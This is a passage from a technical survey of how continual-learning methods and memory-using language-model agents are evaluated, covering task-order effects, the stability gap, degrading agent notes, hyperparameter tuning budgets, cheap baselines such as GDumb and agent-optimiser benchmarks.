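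Bell and Lawrence (2022) point out in *The Effect of Task Ordering in Continual Learning* that published results rarely state the task order used. They trained small networks to sort images of stripes into two categories, and varied the angle or spacing of the stripes between tasks. For each of 21 sets of three tasks, they tried two orders that differed only in which of the last two tasks came first. One order produced 0.11 more forgetting on average and 0.06 lower accuracy.

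They then checked whether chance could explain such differences. Using sequences of six tasks, they trained one network, repeated the run in the same order with a new random seed, and trained a third network in a different order. A new seed changed average forgetting by about 0.005, and a new order changed it significantly more.

The effect of task order depends partly on how the designer divides the material into tasks. In *Task Formulation Matters When Learning Continually*, Nikandrou, Yu and colleagues (2022) trained models to answer questions about photographs, using five random task orders. When each task covered a random group of objects, the final accuracy of plain training from scratch had a standard deviation of 0.78 points across orders. When each task was a type of question, such as counting or naming colours, the standard deviation was 8.83 points. Replay with 500 stored examples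 per past task reduced it to about 0.3 points in both cases.

Nag and colleagues ran seven methods on all 120 orders of split MNIST, without task labels at test time. In one set of experiments, results varied by up to 22% depending on task order. The table gives final accuracy in per cent. All the methods except EWC and the spectral regulariser use some form of replay.

| Method | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation over 120 orders |
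|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 93.2 | 4.8 |
| ER (basic replay) | 89.3 | 5.5 |
| DualNet | 89.2 | 9.0 |
| SER | 88.5 | 5.6 |
| Spectral regulariser | 88.0 | 7.5 |
| DER | 86.5 | 4.9 |
| EWC | 79.3 | 9.8 |

These figures allow a rough estimate of how many orders a comparison needs. A lead of $d$ points stands out from chance when it is about twice its standard error, which requires

$$n \approx \left(\frac{2s}{d}\right)^2$$

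orders, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two methods from one order to another. If the two methods' scores vary independently, $s^2$ is the sum of their squared standard deviations. Confirming ER's ten-point lead over EWC then takes about five orders, and iCaRL's lead of 4.7 points over SER takes about ten. ER's lead of 0.8 points over SER would take about 380, more than exist. An evaluator can manage with fewer by running both methods on the same orders, provided that the orders that are hard for one are also hard for the other.

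### Which orders cause less forgetting

Bell and Lawrence treated tasks as points on a map, with similar tasks close together, and compared the shortest route through all of them with the longest and with a random one. The longest route produced the least forgetting, although they had expected a network to forget least if it moved between similar tasks.

Since the true distance between tasks is usually unknown, they also tried a measure based on the network itself. For a network trained on task $j$, it is

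$$c(j,k) = g_k^{\top} H_j\, g_k$$

Here $g_k$ is the direction of the first training step on task $k$, and $H_j$ describes how sharply the error on task $j$ curves around the current weights. On all four datasets, the task order with the largest total curvature caused less forgetting than the order with the smallest, by 0.098 on split MNIST. However, it caused significantly less forgetting than a random order only on split MNIST. The effect was also smaller with ten tasks from CIFAR-100 than with five from CIFAR-10, although the change of dataset may explain some of that.

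Li and Hiratani (2025), in *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks*, offer an explanation based on a linear network. When the tasks differ only in their inputs, the formula for the final error reduces to a short calculation. Suppose the right answer is 1 on each of three tasks, A, B and C. The similarity is 0.5 between A and B and between B and C, and 0.25 between A and C. The network starts by answering 0 on all three. Training on one task corrects the answer there to 1, and the same correction carries over to the other tasks in proportion to their similarity to the trained task.

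1. Training on A moves the answers on A, B and C to 1, 0.5 and 0.25.
2. If C comes next, it needs a correction of 0.75, which moves the answers to 1.19, 0.88 and 1.
3. B now needs a correction of only 0.125, so the final answers are 1.25, 1 and 1.06.

If B comes before C, both later corrections are 0.5 and the network overshoots more.

| Order | Final answer on A | On B | On C | Total squared error |
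|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1.38 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.20 |
| A, C, B | 1.25 | 1 | 1.06 | 0.07 |

The better order follows both rules that Li and Hiratani derive. It starts with the least typical tasks and ends with the most typical one, and it puts dissimilar tasks next to each other. With five tasks in a similar chain, the worst of the 120 orders had about seven times the error of the best, and following the chain from A to E was among the worst. This fits the earlier linear-regression example, in which nine small steps did more harm than one large jump.

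The two rules also gave better results than their opposites and the average of random orders when image classifiers learned five two-class tasks from each of three datasets. These networks had task labels and trained on each task once, so the results may not hold under other conditions.

A natural-looking task order, in which each task resembles the last, can be unusually hard for a network that keeps changing its weights. Early tests can also be misleading. In one of Li and Hiratani's simulations, the order with the best final result was worse than average until about the fourth task.

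### How much of a ranking survives

Order can affect every method's score without changing which method is best. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Is the Influence of Task Order in Continual Learning?* with software that predicts where a vehicle will go next. The four tasks were urban merging, highway merging, intersections and roundabouts. The researchers trained four algorithms three times on each of the 24 possible orders, for a total of 288 runs.

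One measure of initial error was the distance in metres between the vehicle's true endpoint and the nearest predicted one, taken just after training on each task. Task order explained 71% of the variation in this error and the choice of algorithm 1%. The combination of the two explained 11%, and chance differences between training runs explained 16%. For the other measures of initial error and backward transfer, order's share ranged from 65% to 91%.

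Nearly all of the order effect came from which task was first. Urban merging has only 5,378 training records, while the other tasks have between about 51,000 and 134,000, and the network could learn it only after training on another task. The table shows averages over the four algorithms.

| First task | Error on first task after training on it | Average error on each task after training on it | Average error at the end |
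|---|---|---|---|
| Urban merging | 21.5 m | 6.3 m | 1.3 m |
| Highway merging | 2.8 m | 1.8 m | 1.5 m |
| Intersections | 1.0 m | 1.1 m | 1.5 m |
| Roundabouts | 1.3 m | 1.5 m | 1.5 m |

Among the 18 orders that start with another task, training chance accounted for 51% of the variation in initial error and order for 31%.

The ranking of the four algorithms by initial error was exactly reversed between two task orders that differed only in their last two tasks. Most of the difference arose on urban merging, which came first in both orders, and repeating each order with several seeds showed that it was chance variation between training runs. Without these repeats, the reversal could easily have been mistaken for an effect of task order.

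How consistently the algorithms ranked across task orders depended on the measure. By final error, SyReM was clearly ahead of the runner-up in 17 of the 24 orders, and no other algorithm had a clear lead in any order. By initial error, only four orders had a clear leader, and it was not always the same algorithm.

Backward transfer was especially misleading. Li and colleagues compute it after each stage by comparing the errors on all earlier tasks with the errors just after training on them. With four tasks, the first task makes up all of that comparison after stage 2, half of it after stage 3 and a third after stage 4, so its weight in the average is

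$$\frac{1}{3}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3}\right) = \frac{11}{18}$$

An algorithm that does very badly on its first task and later recovers gets an excellent score for backward transfer, which measures improvement on old tasks. GSM had the best average backward transfer in metres, but its lead came entirely from the six task orders that began with urban merging. Without those orders, SyReM had the best average on all four measures of initial error and backward transfer.

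### What an average over orders hides

Researchers often average each method's results over several random orders so that no method wins through a lucky sequence. This is a sound defence when the question is which method does best on average. Li and colleagues write the quantity being estimated as

$$\text{score} = \sum_{o} q(o) \times \text{expected result on order } o$$

where $q(o)$ is the probability of each order. A plain average makes every order equally likely, which may be wrong for a particular user. A company that enters its largest markets first would never meet the orders that start with the smallest task.

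The average can also hide a failure. SyReM's initial error averages 2.3 metres over all 24 orders, but about 5.4 metres when urban merging, the smallest dataset, comes first and 1.3 metres otherwise. An engineer who saw only the average would not know to avoid starting with that dataset. A standard deviation would show that the error varies, but not which orders to avoid.

Li and colleagues recommend stating which task orders an average covers and breaking results down by order and by starting task. They also recommend reporting the final error and the initial error without the first task. When there are too many tasks to run every order, they suggest sampling orders so that each task comes first equally often.

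Nag and colleagues instead try to make the learner less sensitive to order. Their method divides the sequence into small groups of tasks, trains on every order within each group, and merges the best result into a slower-changing network. On split MNIST, this cut SER's standard deviation from 5.6 to 1.8 points but took about four times as long. The method also needs the data for a whole group at once, so the tasks no longer arrive strictly one by one.

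### When tasks come back

Most sequences show each task once, but in ordinary work the same kinds of task return. Returning tasks might help plain sequential training, because each visit lets the model relearn some of what it has forgotten since the last one. In Evron and colleagues' linear model, very little forgetting remained after ten rounds of alternating between two tasks.

That model assumes that one setting of the weights solves both tasks. In Continual World, plain training had lower average performance after two passes through the ten robot tasks than after one. Two passes are far fewer than ten rounds, so these results don't rule out that plain training would recover on a longer recurring stream.

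Returning tasks also make language-model agents harder to test, because an agent can reuse its stored answer to an unchanged question without having learned anything more general. Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026) avoid this in *Continual-ARC* by giving the agent a new input each time a task returns. They screened about two hundred benchmarks and methods and found none that combined this with irregular returns, a growing set of tasks and a charge for feedback.

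The tasks come from ARC-AGI, a collection of puzzles in which a hidden rule turns one coloured grid into another. A generator can produce any number of new grids for each rule. The main stream has 200 puzzles, eight for each of 25 rules. About four rules are active at a time. Each stays active for about three puzzles and then is inactive for about thirty, and new rules keep appearing until round 97. The learner sees a code identifying the rule, so this is a labelled test.

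For each puzzle, the learner can submit an answer or request a demonstration, which is another example of the rule at work. Each wrong answer or demonstration uses one unit of a 16-unit budget, with a limit of eight of each. Failing the puzzle counts as using all 16 units. A learner that requests two demonstrations, gives one wrong answer and then succeeds has used 3/16 of its budget, or about 19%.

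Lenton and colleagues compare each learner with a reset version whose memory they erase before every puzzle. On the stream, the share learned is

$$L = \frac{\text{budget used by reset learner} - \text{budget used by learner}}{\text{budget used by reset learner} - \text{budget used with perfect memory}}$$

A learner with perfect memory would need as much effort as the reset learner the first time a rule appears and none when the rule returns. After the stream, the learner is frozen and given 100 new puzzles from the 25 familiar rules, to measure memorisation, and 100 from rules it has never seen, to measure generalisation.

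### What the agents kept

The main agent software in the study, prime-agent, carries written notes from one puzzle to the next. Lenton and colleagues ran it with its standard prompts, then with a request to save anything that might help, and then with expert instructions to write a program for each rule, check it against the demonstrations, save it and reuse it. They compared it with two simple systems. One automatically stores the demonstrations it has used its budget to obtain and shows them again without using more budget. The other also stores programs that reproduce the demonstrations. The table gives the share of the budget that each system saved on familiar rules, compared with its own reset version.

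| System | Qwen3.5-9B | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with its own memory | −0.01 | 0.25 |
| Agent asked to save freely | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| Agent with expert instructions | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| Stored demonstrations | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Stored demonstrations and programs | 0.65 | 0.81 |

Left to itself, the agent saved less than a system that only kept old examples. In GLM's case, the records show that the agent wrote down a rule for every task, but the right note reached the model on 40 of the 154 occasions when a task returned. This was because the software showed only six notes per puzzle and chose them before it had information about which task was next.

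GPT-6 Luna, running in prime-agent and two other agent programs, also showed no measurable savings with their standard prompts. In prime-agent, it never marked a note for use in later sessions. In hermes-agent, it loaded its saved skills on every return, but they contained only general advice. The expert instructions raised the savings to between 0.62 and 0.72 in all three programs, so the software could store and reuse the relevant information once the model was told what to keep.

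Those instructions contain much of the solution, because the experts already knew that a short program can express each rule. They show what the software can do when somebody understands the work in advance, whereas an agent facing unfamiliar work would have to work out for itself how to structure its notes. The comparison may also understate what prime-agent can do, because its Python skills failed to load in these runs.

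No agent that relied on notes or programs saved a measurable amount on unfamiliar rules. Qwen did better when the researchers trained its weights between rounds to imitate GLM's replies, saving 0.57 on familiar rules and 0.29 on unfamiliar ones. Part of this gain came from learning to use the agent software, prime-agent. The untrained model solved 18 of the 100 unfamiliar puzzles inside prime-agent and 31 in a simpler loop, while the trained model solved 47 to 52 inside prime-agent. The method also needs a stronger model as a teacher. Having GLM write Qwen's notes saved nothing on unfamiliar rules, so the teacher's help alone does not explain the advantage of training the weights.

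These results come mostly from small models on the easiest of the three ARC collections. They also come from one fixed stream, so nobody yet knows how much the savings would change if tasks returned on a different schedule.

### Between one test and the next

A table of scores with one row per task doesn't show what happens during training. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual Evaluation for Lifelong Learning*, tested networks after every update and found that accuracy on old tasks dropped sharply at the start of each new task and then partly recovered. They call this the stability gap.

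They measured it with the average minimum accuracy, which takes the lowest score each old task reached at any time after the network had learned it:

$$\text{average minimum accuracy} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\,\min_{u > u_j} a_j(u)$$

Here $a_j(u)$ is the accuracy on task $j$ after update $u$, $u_j$ is the last update of training on that task, and $T$ is the number of tasks so far. On 100 classes of photograph split into 20 tasks, a network with replay ended with an average accuracy of 32.9%. Its average minimum accuracy was 0.5%, no better than guessing among all 100 classes. When the network was tested every 1,000 updates instead of after every update, the measured average minimum was 3.6%, so even fairly frequent tests missed the lowest accuracies.

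The gap appeared with replay, EWC, Synaptic Intelligence and Learning without Forgetting, and under all three task-label conditions. It was larger when consecutive tasks were less alike. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) reports that it occurs even when the network keeps all its old data and trains on old and new together, so storing more examples cannot remove it.

A likely reason is that a network makes few mistakes on its old examples when a new task starts, so they barely influence the first updates, while the many mistakes on new examples change the weights a lot. The old examples begin to counteract these changes only after their own error has risen.

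The drop matters more if people use the network while it is learning. A company that trains a copy offline before releasing it would not expose users to the drop, though it might still waste computation on relearning. A robot that learns while it works could fail at a familiar job just after starting a new one, and De Lange and colleagues warn that an attacker who controls the incoming data could trigger such drops deliberately. The average minimum does not show how long a drop lasts, so an evaluator would also want to record recovery time.

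### Notes that get worse with rewriting

An agent with frozen weights has no stability gap of this kind, but the timing of updates and tests also matters for its written memory. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) had language models distil records of successful task attempts into general lessons. One version wrote its lessons after seeing all the records, and the other revised them batch by batch. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the lessons revised in batches scored 17 to 38 percentage points lower. Both versions used the same records, so the loss came from repeated rewriting.

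They also took 19 ARC puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory and let it write lessons from the correct solutions. Its score stayed at 100% when it wrote the lessons from all the puzzles at once, but fell to 52.6% (10 of 19) after ten rounds when it revised them after each puzzle.

The 100% partly reflects the choice of puzzles that the model had already solved. A larger set of 33 puzzles, each of which the model could solve at least once in ten tries, gives a fairer measure of the harm. The model's average success rate on a single try was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of consolidation and 38.5% after ten, a total drop of 20 points.

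The lessons often helped before they hurt, so a memory system's benchmark score depends on when the benchmark stops. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, an agent without memory succeeded 20% of the time. With lessons from eight examples it succeeded 64% of the time, but with lessons from 128 examples it fell back to 20%. Zhang and colleagues saw performance rise and fall in a similar way when a coding agent managed its own memory over 400 steps of ARC puzzles.

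| Model | No memory | Best score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

The best score is the highest of several tests, so chance inflates it somewhat. Claude Sonnet 5 still finished eight points above its score without memory, while GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro finished ten points below theirs.

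An agent in ordinary use cannot write its notes from the whole collection, because most of its tasks have not happened yet. But it can keep the original records and occasionally rewrite its lessons from them, instead of revising the previous lessons each time. In a separate test, the model could keep, delete or summarise records. It mostly kept them, and it was about twice as accurate as when it had to summarise after every round. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend storing the raw records, but note that they grow without limit as the agent keeps working.

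## Tuning, memory and computing budgets

Keeping every raw record, as Zhang and colleagues recommend, is easy when storage is unlimited. Benchmark designers usually specify the tasks and their order precisely, but they are often vaguer about how much a method may store and compute, and how many practice runs its developers may use before the scored run. Any of these limits can determine which method ranks first.

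### Practice lives

Every learning method has hyperparameters, which are settings that training does not adjust. Examples include the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight change, and the strength of EWC's penalty. Researchers usually choose hyperparameters by lifetime tuning.

1. They list candidate values for each setting and combine them.
2. They train a fresh learner on the whole task sequence with each combination.
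3. They compare the learners' final scores and keep the best combination.
4. They run the same sequence again with that combination and report the result.

In step 3, researchers should score the learners on examples that they do not use for the final result, but some developers of well-known methods tuned directly on the test data.

A deployed agent that stops learning after a year can't be restarted from the first day with a smaller learning rate. Meinert and colleagues therefore object that lifetime tuning, in which researchers choose settings after seeing the whole run, leaks information about the future to the agent. The leak matters most for problems that appear late, such as loss of plasticity, because researchers can choose settings that avoid them.

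Mesbahi, Mohammad Panahi and colleagues (2024) proposed tuning an agent's settings on only the first k per cent of its lifetime, then running new agents with those settings for the full lifetime. In Jelly Bean World they tuned on the first 300,000 of 1.5 million steps, or 20%. They used 1% for a catching game that changes over time, a task of balancing a pole on a cart without episodes, and a simulated four-legged robot that learns to walk and then has to run.

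Short tuning favoured settings that made agents learn fast. In the catching game, it gave the DQN algorithm a learning rate of 0.001, ten times the rate from lifetime tuning. Agents tuned briefly could learn faster at first than agents tuned over their whole lifetime, but their performance soon declined. When Mesbahi and colleagues added remedies for lost plasticity, the best remedy depended on the environment.

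| Environment | Share used for tuning | Did best | Did badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catching game | 1% | Nearly all remedies | Layer normalisation |
| Pole balancing | 1% | Layer normalisation | CReLU |
| Jelly Bean World | 20% | Pull towards starting weights | Layer normalisation |
| Walking, then running | 1% | CReLU with weight normalisation | Pull towards starting weights |

Layer normalisation rescales the signals inside each layer, and CReLU keeps half the units active by passing on each signal together with its negative. The rule for choosing settings also affected the results. In pole balancing, CReLU did well when the researchers picked the settings whose worst run scored highest, and poorly when they chose by average or final reward.

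The group's later paper, *Position: Lifetime tuning is incompatible with continual reinforcement learning* (2025), reports that all algorithms succeed equally under lifetime tuning, but continual algorithms beat standard ones when tuning covers only a fraction of the lifetime. The group offers this as an explanation for the field's mixed progress. A benchmark that allows lifetime tuning may show no difference between an algorithm that can handle problems on its own and one that needs a researcher to foresee them.

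Tuning on 1% of a lifetime still assumes that the agent can be run more than once. Mesbahi and colleagues list hyperparameter ranges for DQN that make 960 combinations, and they used ten seeds per combination. If they tried every combination, the search used as much experience as 96 lifetimes. A company with a simulator could run this search, but a single robot learning on the job could not.

### How much realistic tuning costs

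On standard image benchmarks, realistic tuning performs only slightly worse than lifetime tuning on average. In *Hyperparameter Selection in Continual Learning*, Lee, Hellan and colleagues (2024) compared lifetime tuning with four alternatives. The one that needs the least computation tunes on the first task and keeps those settings, while the other three choose new settings for each task. For a method with 90 combinations of settings and a sequence of ten tasks, lifetime tuning takes 910 rounds of training on a task, including the final run, and first-task tuning takes 100.

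None of the five approaches was consistently best. When all tasks had the same number of classes, first-task tuning scored lower than lifetime tuning by an average of 0.62 points without task labels and 0.91 points with them. This partly supports researchers who tune over the whole sequence, since tuning on only the first task would have changed their published scores little on average.

However, the ranking of the methods changes in ways the average does not show. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of five replay methods measured without task labels on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

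| Method | Combinations tried | Lifetime tuning | First-task tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ER (basic replay) | 10 | 28.0 | 28.5 |
| iCaRL | 10 | 37.1 | 36.4 |
| ER-ACE | 10 | 38.9 | 36.9 |
| DER++ | 90 | 39.9 | 36.0 |
| ESMER | 30 | 47.3 | 46.7 |

DER++ falls from second place to fourth. On CORe50, another image collection, it led ESMER by almost seven points after lifetime tuning but trailed it by one after first-task tuning. Each score averages only three runs, so the one-point deficit could be chance, but the loss of the lead probably is not.

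Lee and colleagues were surprised that the first task was such a good guide to settings for later ones, and they warn that relying on it would fail if later tasks needed different settings. Each experiment drew its tasks from a single dataset, so ten classes of photographs could be a good guide to the next ten.

Cha and Cho (2024), in *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, made the test harder by tuning each method on one dataset and testing it on another with the same number of tasks and classes. They tried 30 random hyperparameter combinations per method, each on five class orders, and ran about 8,000 experiments. On the 100 ImageNet classes used for tuning, the newer methods generally beat the older ones, as their developers had reported. When they applied the chosen settings to 100 different ImageNet classes, the recent methods FOSTER and MEMO fell well behind older ones such as WA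 and PODNet. BEEF, also recent, broke down numerically with some random seeds.

DER (unrelated to DER++), which enlarges the network for every task, did well on both sets of classes. The newer methods had beaten it by only a small margin in their original papers. Some of the apparent progress on this benchmark therefore came from fitting settings more closely to one set of photographs.

### A method that hardly learns continually

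*GDumb* (Prabhu, Torr and Dokania, 2020) tested how far a method could get with almost no continual learning. The first of the method's two parts is a store that holds a fixed number of images, divided equally among the classes seen so far. It fills greedily, accepting a new image if that image's class is below its share. If the store is full, it first deletes a random image from the largest class. A store with room for 500 images would hold about 250 of each class after two classes and 50 of each after ten.

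The second part is a neural network, which GDumb trains only when a prediction is needed, from scratch and on the stored images alone. The network keeps no weights from one test to the next, so it cannot forget earlier training.

Prabhu and colleagues ran GDumb in ten published set-ups, without tuning it for any of them, and compared it with the methods that other researchers had tested there. The table gives some of the final accuracies in per cent. "One pass" means that a method may use each incoming image only once unless it has stored that image.

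| Benchmark | Task label | Images stored | GDumb | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST, one pass | No | 500 | 91.9 | 87.6 |
| Split CIFAR-10, one pass | No | 1,000 | 61.3 | 49.3 |
| Split CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | No | 2,000 | 24.1 | 46.9 |
| Split Tiny ImageNet | Yes | 9,000 | 57.3 | 56.0 |
| Split CIFAR-100, one pass | Yes | About 1,100 | 60.3 | 68.5 |

The most awkward result for the field is on CIFAR-10, where the rival methods trained on 50,000 images and scored lower than a network trained on only 1,000 of them. Whatever the rivals retained from the rest of the stream did not outweigh the advantage of training from scratch. A good score on that benchmark is therefore weak evidence of continual learning, since a method that does almost none of it scores higher.

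GDumb clearly loses to other methods when it stores few images per class. With 2,000 images for 100 classes, it has only 20 per class, and methods such as BiC, which learn from the whole stream, score nearly twice as high. This is evidence that continual training helps on that benchmark. GDumb is therefore useful for checking a benchmark as well as for comparison with other methods.

*Practical Recommendations for Replay-based Continual Learning Methods* (2022) rejects GDumb as a continual learning strategy because it must retrain from scratch for each new task. The objection is reasonable for a robot that needs to act at every moment, but the benchmarks are still open to criticism because their rules allowed the retraining.

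### Counting memory and computation

GDumb also benefits from a gap in the one-pass rule, which limits how often a method may use the stream but not how often it may use its store. In the supplement by Prabhu and colleagues, a version of GDumb with 500 stored CIFAR-10 images scored 28.4% after 8 passes through the store, 37.8% after 32, 43.9% after 128 and 47.5% after 512. The best rival with the same store scored 40.0%, so GDumb would have needed between 32 and 128 passes to overtake it. This range is approximate because the supplement used a different network from the main comparison.

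Training GDumb once took 60 seconds, compared with 250 for EWC, 449 for A-GEM and 5,238 for GEM, the method of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, even though GDumb ran on a slower graphics card. But that time covers only a single test. Scoring GDumb after each of ten tasks would require training it ten times, which could take about 600 seconds, more than EWC or A-GEM needs.

Memory budgets that count images have a similar loophole. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels takes 3,072 bytes uncompressed, and the same image shrunk to 8 by 8 takes 192, so 16 small images fit in the space of one. *Dissecting Continual Learning a Structural and Data Analysis* (2023) tested extreme shrinking with GDumb, keeping the size of the store fixed, and raised final accuracy by 6% to 67% over the best existing replay systems. Counting only images also ignores whatever else a method stores. EWC, for instance, needs room for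 about four times the network's weights during training.

Cha and Cho also compared class-incremental methods on training time and number of weights. DER was the most accurate and trained fairly quickly, but its number of weights grew in proportion to the number of tasks. BiC, BEEF and MEMO took at least as long to train and were less accurate. A benchmark that limits only training time would favour DER, while one that also limits network size might rule it out after enough tasks. Meinert and colleagues want evaluators to state limits on storage, network size and computation, because a learner can avoid forgetting by using more of these resources.

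### Features that never change

Another cheap baseline freezes a network's features and trains only its final layer, so new tasks cannot overwrite the features.

Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues (2024) took this to an extreme by using features that nobody had trained at all. They passed the raw pixels through a random transformation, fixed before any data arrived, and trained a linear classifier on the output. These random features turned out better than those that deep networks had learned continually from a single pass through the stream. With a pretrained model, as Precog's *Random Representations for Continual Learning* reports, training only a linear classifier on the frozen features beats most methods that keep adjusting the model or its prompts. (Precog is a research group at IIIT Hyderabad, in India.)

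Cha and Cho found a similar pattern with pretrained models. In one comparison, the oldest of the methods that classify from a pretrained model's features did best and was among those that needed the least computation. The benchmarks favored this approach. The model had been pretrained on ImageNet, and two of the three test collections, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, contain unusual pictures of objects that ImageNet also covers, so the model had already learned those classes before the sequence began. Frozen features should do worse on material unlike anything in the pretraining, so researchers need tasks of that kind to show the value of continued training.

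### How many layers may change

Researchers can train any share of a network, from almost none to all of it, but most comparisons of methods use only one setting. In *Same Methods, Different Rankings*, Iordache, Burceanu and Dascalu (2026) varied this setting for five standard methods. They used a ResNet-18, which has eight blocks of layers, and started from random weights. They trained the last one, two, three or six blocks, or all eight, and kept the rest frozen throughout. They tested on five image collections, with 11 task orders for each and task labels given.

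The table shows average accuracy on CIFAR-100.

| Method | Last block | Last six blocks | All eight blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DER | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Synaptic Intelligence | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Online EWC | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| GEM | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.71 |

The top two methods stay on top. Below them, GEM moves from joint last to third, and Synaptic Intelligence from third to last. To measure such changes, Iordache and colleagues use Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings pair by pair:

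$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Averaged over depths and task orders, τ ranged from 0.49 on Fashion MNIST (clothing pictures) to 0.79 on KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters). This means that, of the ten pairs the five methods form, roughly seven or eight were in the same order on Fashion MNIST and roughly nine on KMNIST.

Trainable depth may not explain all of the disagreement. Iordache and colleagues used the same settings at every depth, including a single EWC penalty strength, and they acknowledge that retuning might change the rankings. On the easier collections, many scores differ by only a few hundredths, so chance can change the order of methods with similar scores. The paper also describes DER as an expanding network in one place and as a kind of replay in another, so it is unclear which method its DER results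 belong to. However, the CIFAR-100 results for GEM and Synaptic Intelligence change much more with depth than they vary between task orders, and a reader who saw results for only one depth would draw the wrong conclusion about both methods.

### Optimising an agent twice

For language-model agents, the counterpart of tuning is rewriting the software around the model. An agent optimiser runs the agent on a set of tasks, examines its failures, and edits its prompt, tools or code. Developers usually report the improvement on the same tasks, which resembles lifetime tuning.

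In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (July 2026), Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi tested whether the gains last through a second round of optimisation. They used hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line computer work, and an agent running on GPT-5.5. Each optimiser had 200 attempts to improve the agent on 12 tasks. They scored the agent on those 12 tasks and ten new ones, then gave the optimiser another 200 attempts on all 22. They ran each task twice for every score, and the table gives the percentage of runs passed.

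| Optimiser | First 12 tasks | All 22, after round one | All 22, after round two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5 | 56.8 | 56.8 |
| GEPA | 70.8 | 54.5 | 72.7 |
| Meta Harness | 66.6 | 68.2 | 59.1 |
| RELAI-VCL | 79.2 | 72.7 | 77.3 |

GEPA, which rewrites prompts, came second on the first 12 tasks and last on the larger set. Its prompt had grown from 5 lines to 103, much of it advice about particular tasks. Meta Harness, which edits code, made general repairs that helped on new tasks, but its second round made the agent worse. RELAI-VCL rejects any edit that fixes one task by breaking another the agent could already do, and it had the highest score at each stage.

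Wang and colleagues work for the company that makes RELAI-VCL, and their comparison rests on few runs. The full set of 22 tasks gives 44 runs, so one run is worth 2.3 points. GEPA trailed the unoptimised agent by one run after round one, and RELAI-VCL finished two runs ahead of GEPA. Converting the scores to run counts and subtracting the first column from the second suggests that Meta Harness passed 14 of the 20 runs on new tasks after round one, RELAI-VCL 13, the original agent 10 and GEPA 7. The rejection rule may well protect old skills, but this comparison does not show that it produces edits that transfer better than Meta Harness's.

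The final column also scores agents on tasks that their optimisers had just used for tuning. Testing on a third set of new tasks would show whether GEPA's recovery carries over or depends on another 92 lines of task-specific advice. Wang and colleagues add that deployed agents can rarely be tuned and tested this way, because developers often have one record of a failure and no way to repeat it or check a fix.

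### Is equal treatment fair?

Defenders of current practice can argue that a comparison is fair if every method receives the same tuning, and that any stricter budget is arbitrary. There is some support for the second argument. Mesbahi and colleagues tuned on 1% of the lifetime in some environments and 20% in another. In Jelly Bean World, raising the share from 1% to 20% improved CReLU but made layer normalisation worse, so a single percentage would have favoured one of them.

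Giving every method the same tuning is harder to defend, because it helps some methods more than others. Lee and colleagues tested methods without task labels, and I average here over the four image collections that they split into equal tasks. DER++, which has three settings to choose, scored 2.4 points lower after first-task tuning than after lifetime tuning, while basic replay, which has one, scored 0.2 points higher. Lifetime tuning thus gave DER++ an advantage that it would lose in use, and did not help basic replay. GDumb uses the same settings everywhere, so lifetime tuning would not have helped it.

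It is also unclear what counts as an equal tuning budget. Lee and colleagues tried every combination on a grid, so DER++ had nine times as many trials as basic replay. Cha and Cho gave every method 30 trials, which cover one or two settings well but six only thinly. A full grid gives more trials to complicated methods, while a fixed number of trials may leave them badly tuned.

An evaluator can avoid picking one arbitrary budget by reporting scores at several, as Mesbahi and colleagues did for tuning and Prabhu and colleagues did for passes through the store. Users can then find the score at the budget their robot or company has. The same applies to money, and CL-Bench already reports the cost of each agent's run beside its gain.

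### What to declare

Readers can judge such comparisons only if researchers publish the following details.

- How many combinations of settings they tried for each method, on which data, and how much of the test sequence those data covered.
- How much each method stored, in bytes, including copies of the network's weights and any written notes as well as images.
- How much computation each method used, including tuning and any retraining before a test.
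- Which layers could change, and what data the model had learned from before the sequence began.
- For language-model agents, how many attempts the optimiser had at each task, whether the final test reused those tasks, and limits in the software such as the length at which it condenses a conversation.
- The scores of GDumb and of a linear classifier on frozen features or, for agents, of the unoptimised agent, under the same limits.

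## Whether test results carry over to ordinary persistent work

Even if a benchmark's designers publish all these details, its scores may not predict well how an agent will do in an actual job. Coding assistants and personal agents now work in persistent sessions, in which the conversation, files and memory carry over from one task to the next. Researchers disagree about what kind of task sequence can test these agents.

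Asawa and colleagues argue that a chain of existing benchmark tasks cannot test learning, because such tasks are usually independent of one another. The alternative is a stream built to reward learning, but Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) argue in *No Reset* that such streams cannot show whether an ordinary persistent session helps or hurts performance on ordinary tasks.

CL-Bench and chains of ordinary tasks both measure roughly the same quantity, how much an agent gains from keeping its history. CL-Bench's designers made sure that there is something to gain, whereas nobody has done so for a chain of ordinary tasks. A company that wants to leave a coding agent running all week needs results from ordinary tasks, unless its work resembles CL-Bench.

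### Why ordinary tasks are hard to chain

*ChainWorld* (Siu, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) joins two to four tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer work, and keeps the original graders. Simply running the tasks one after another often breaks the test, because an earlier task may close a program that a later one needs, delete a file, or leave it unclear which document the next instruction means.

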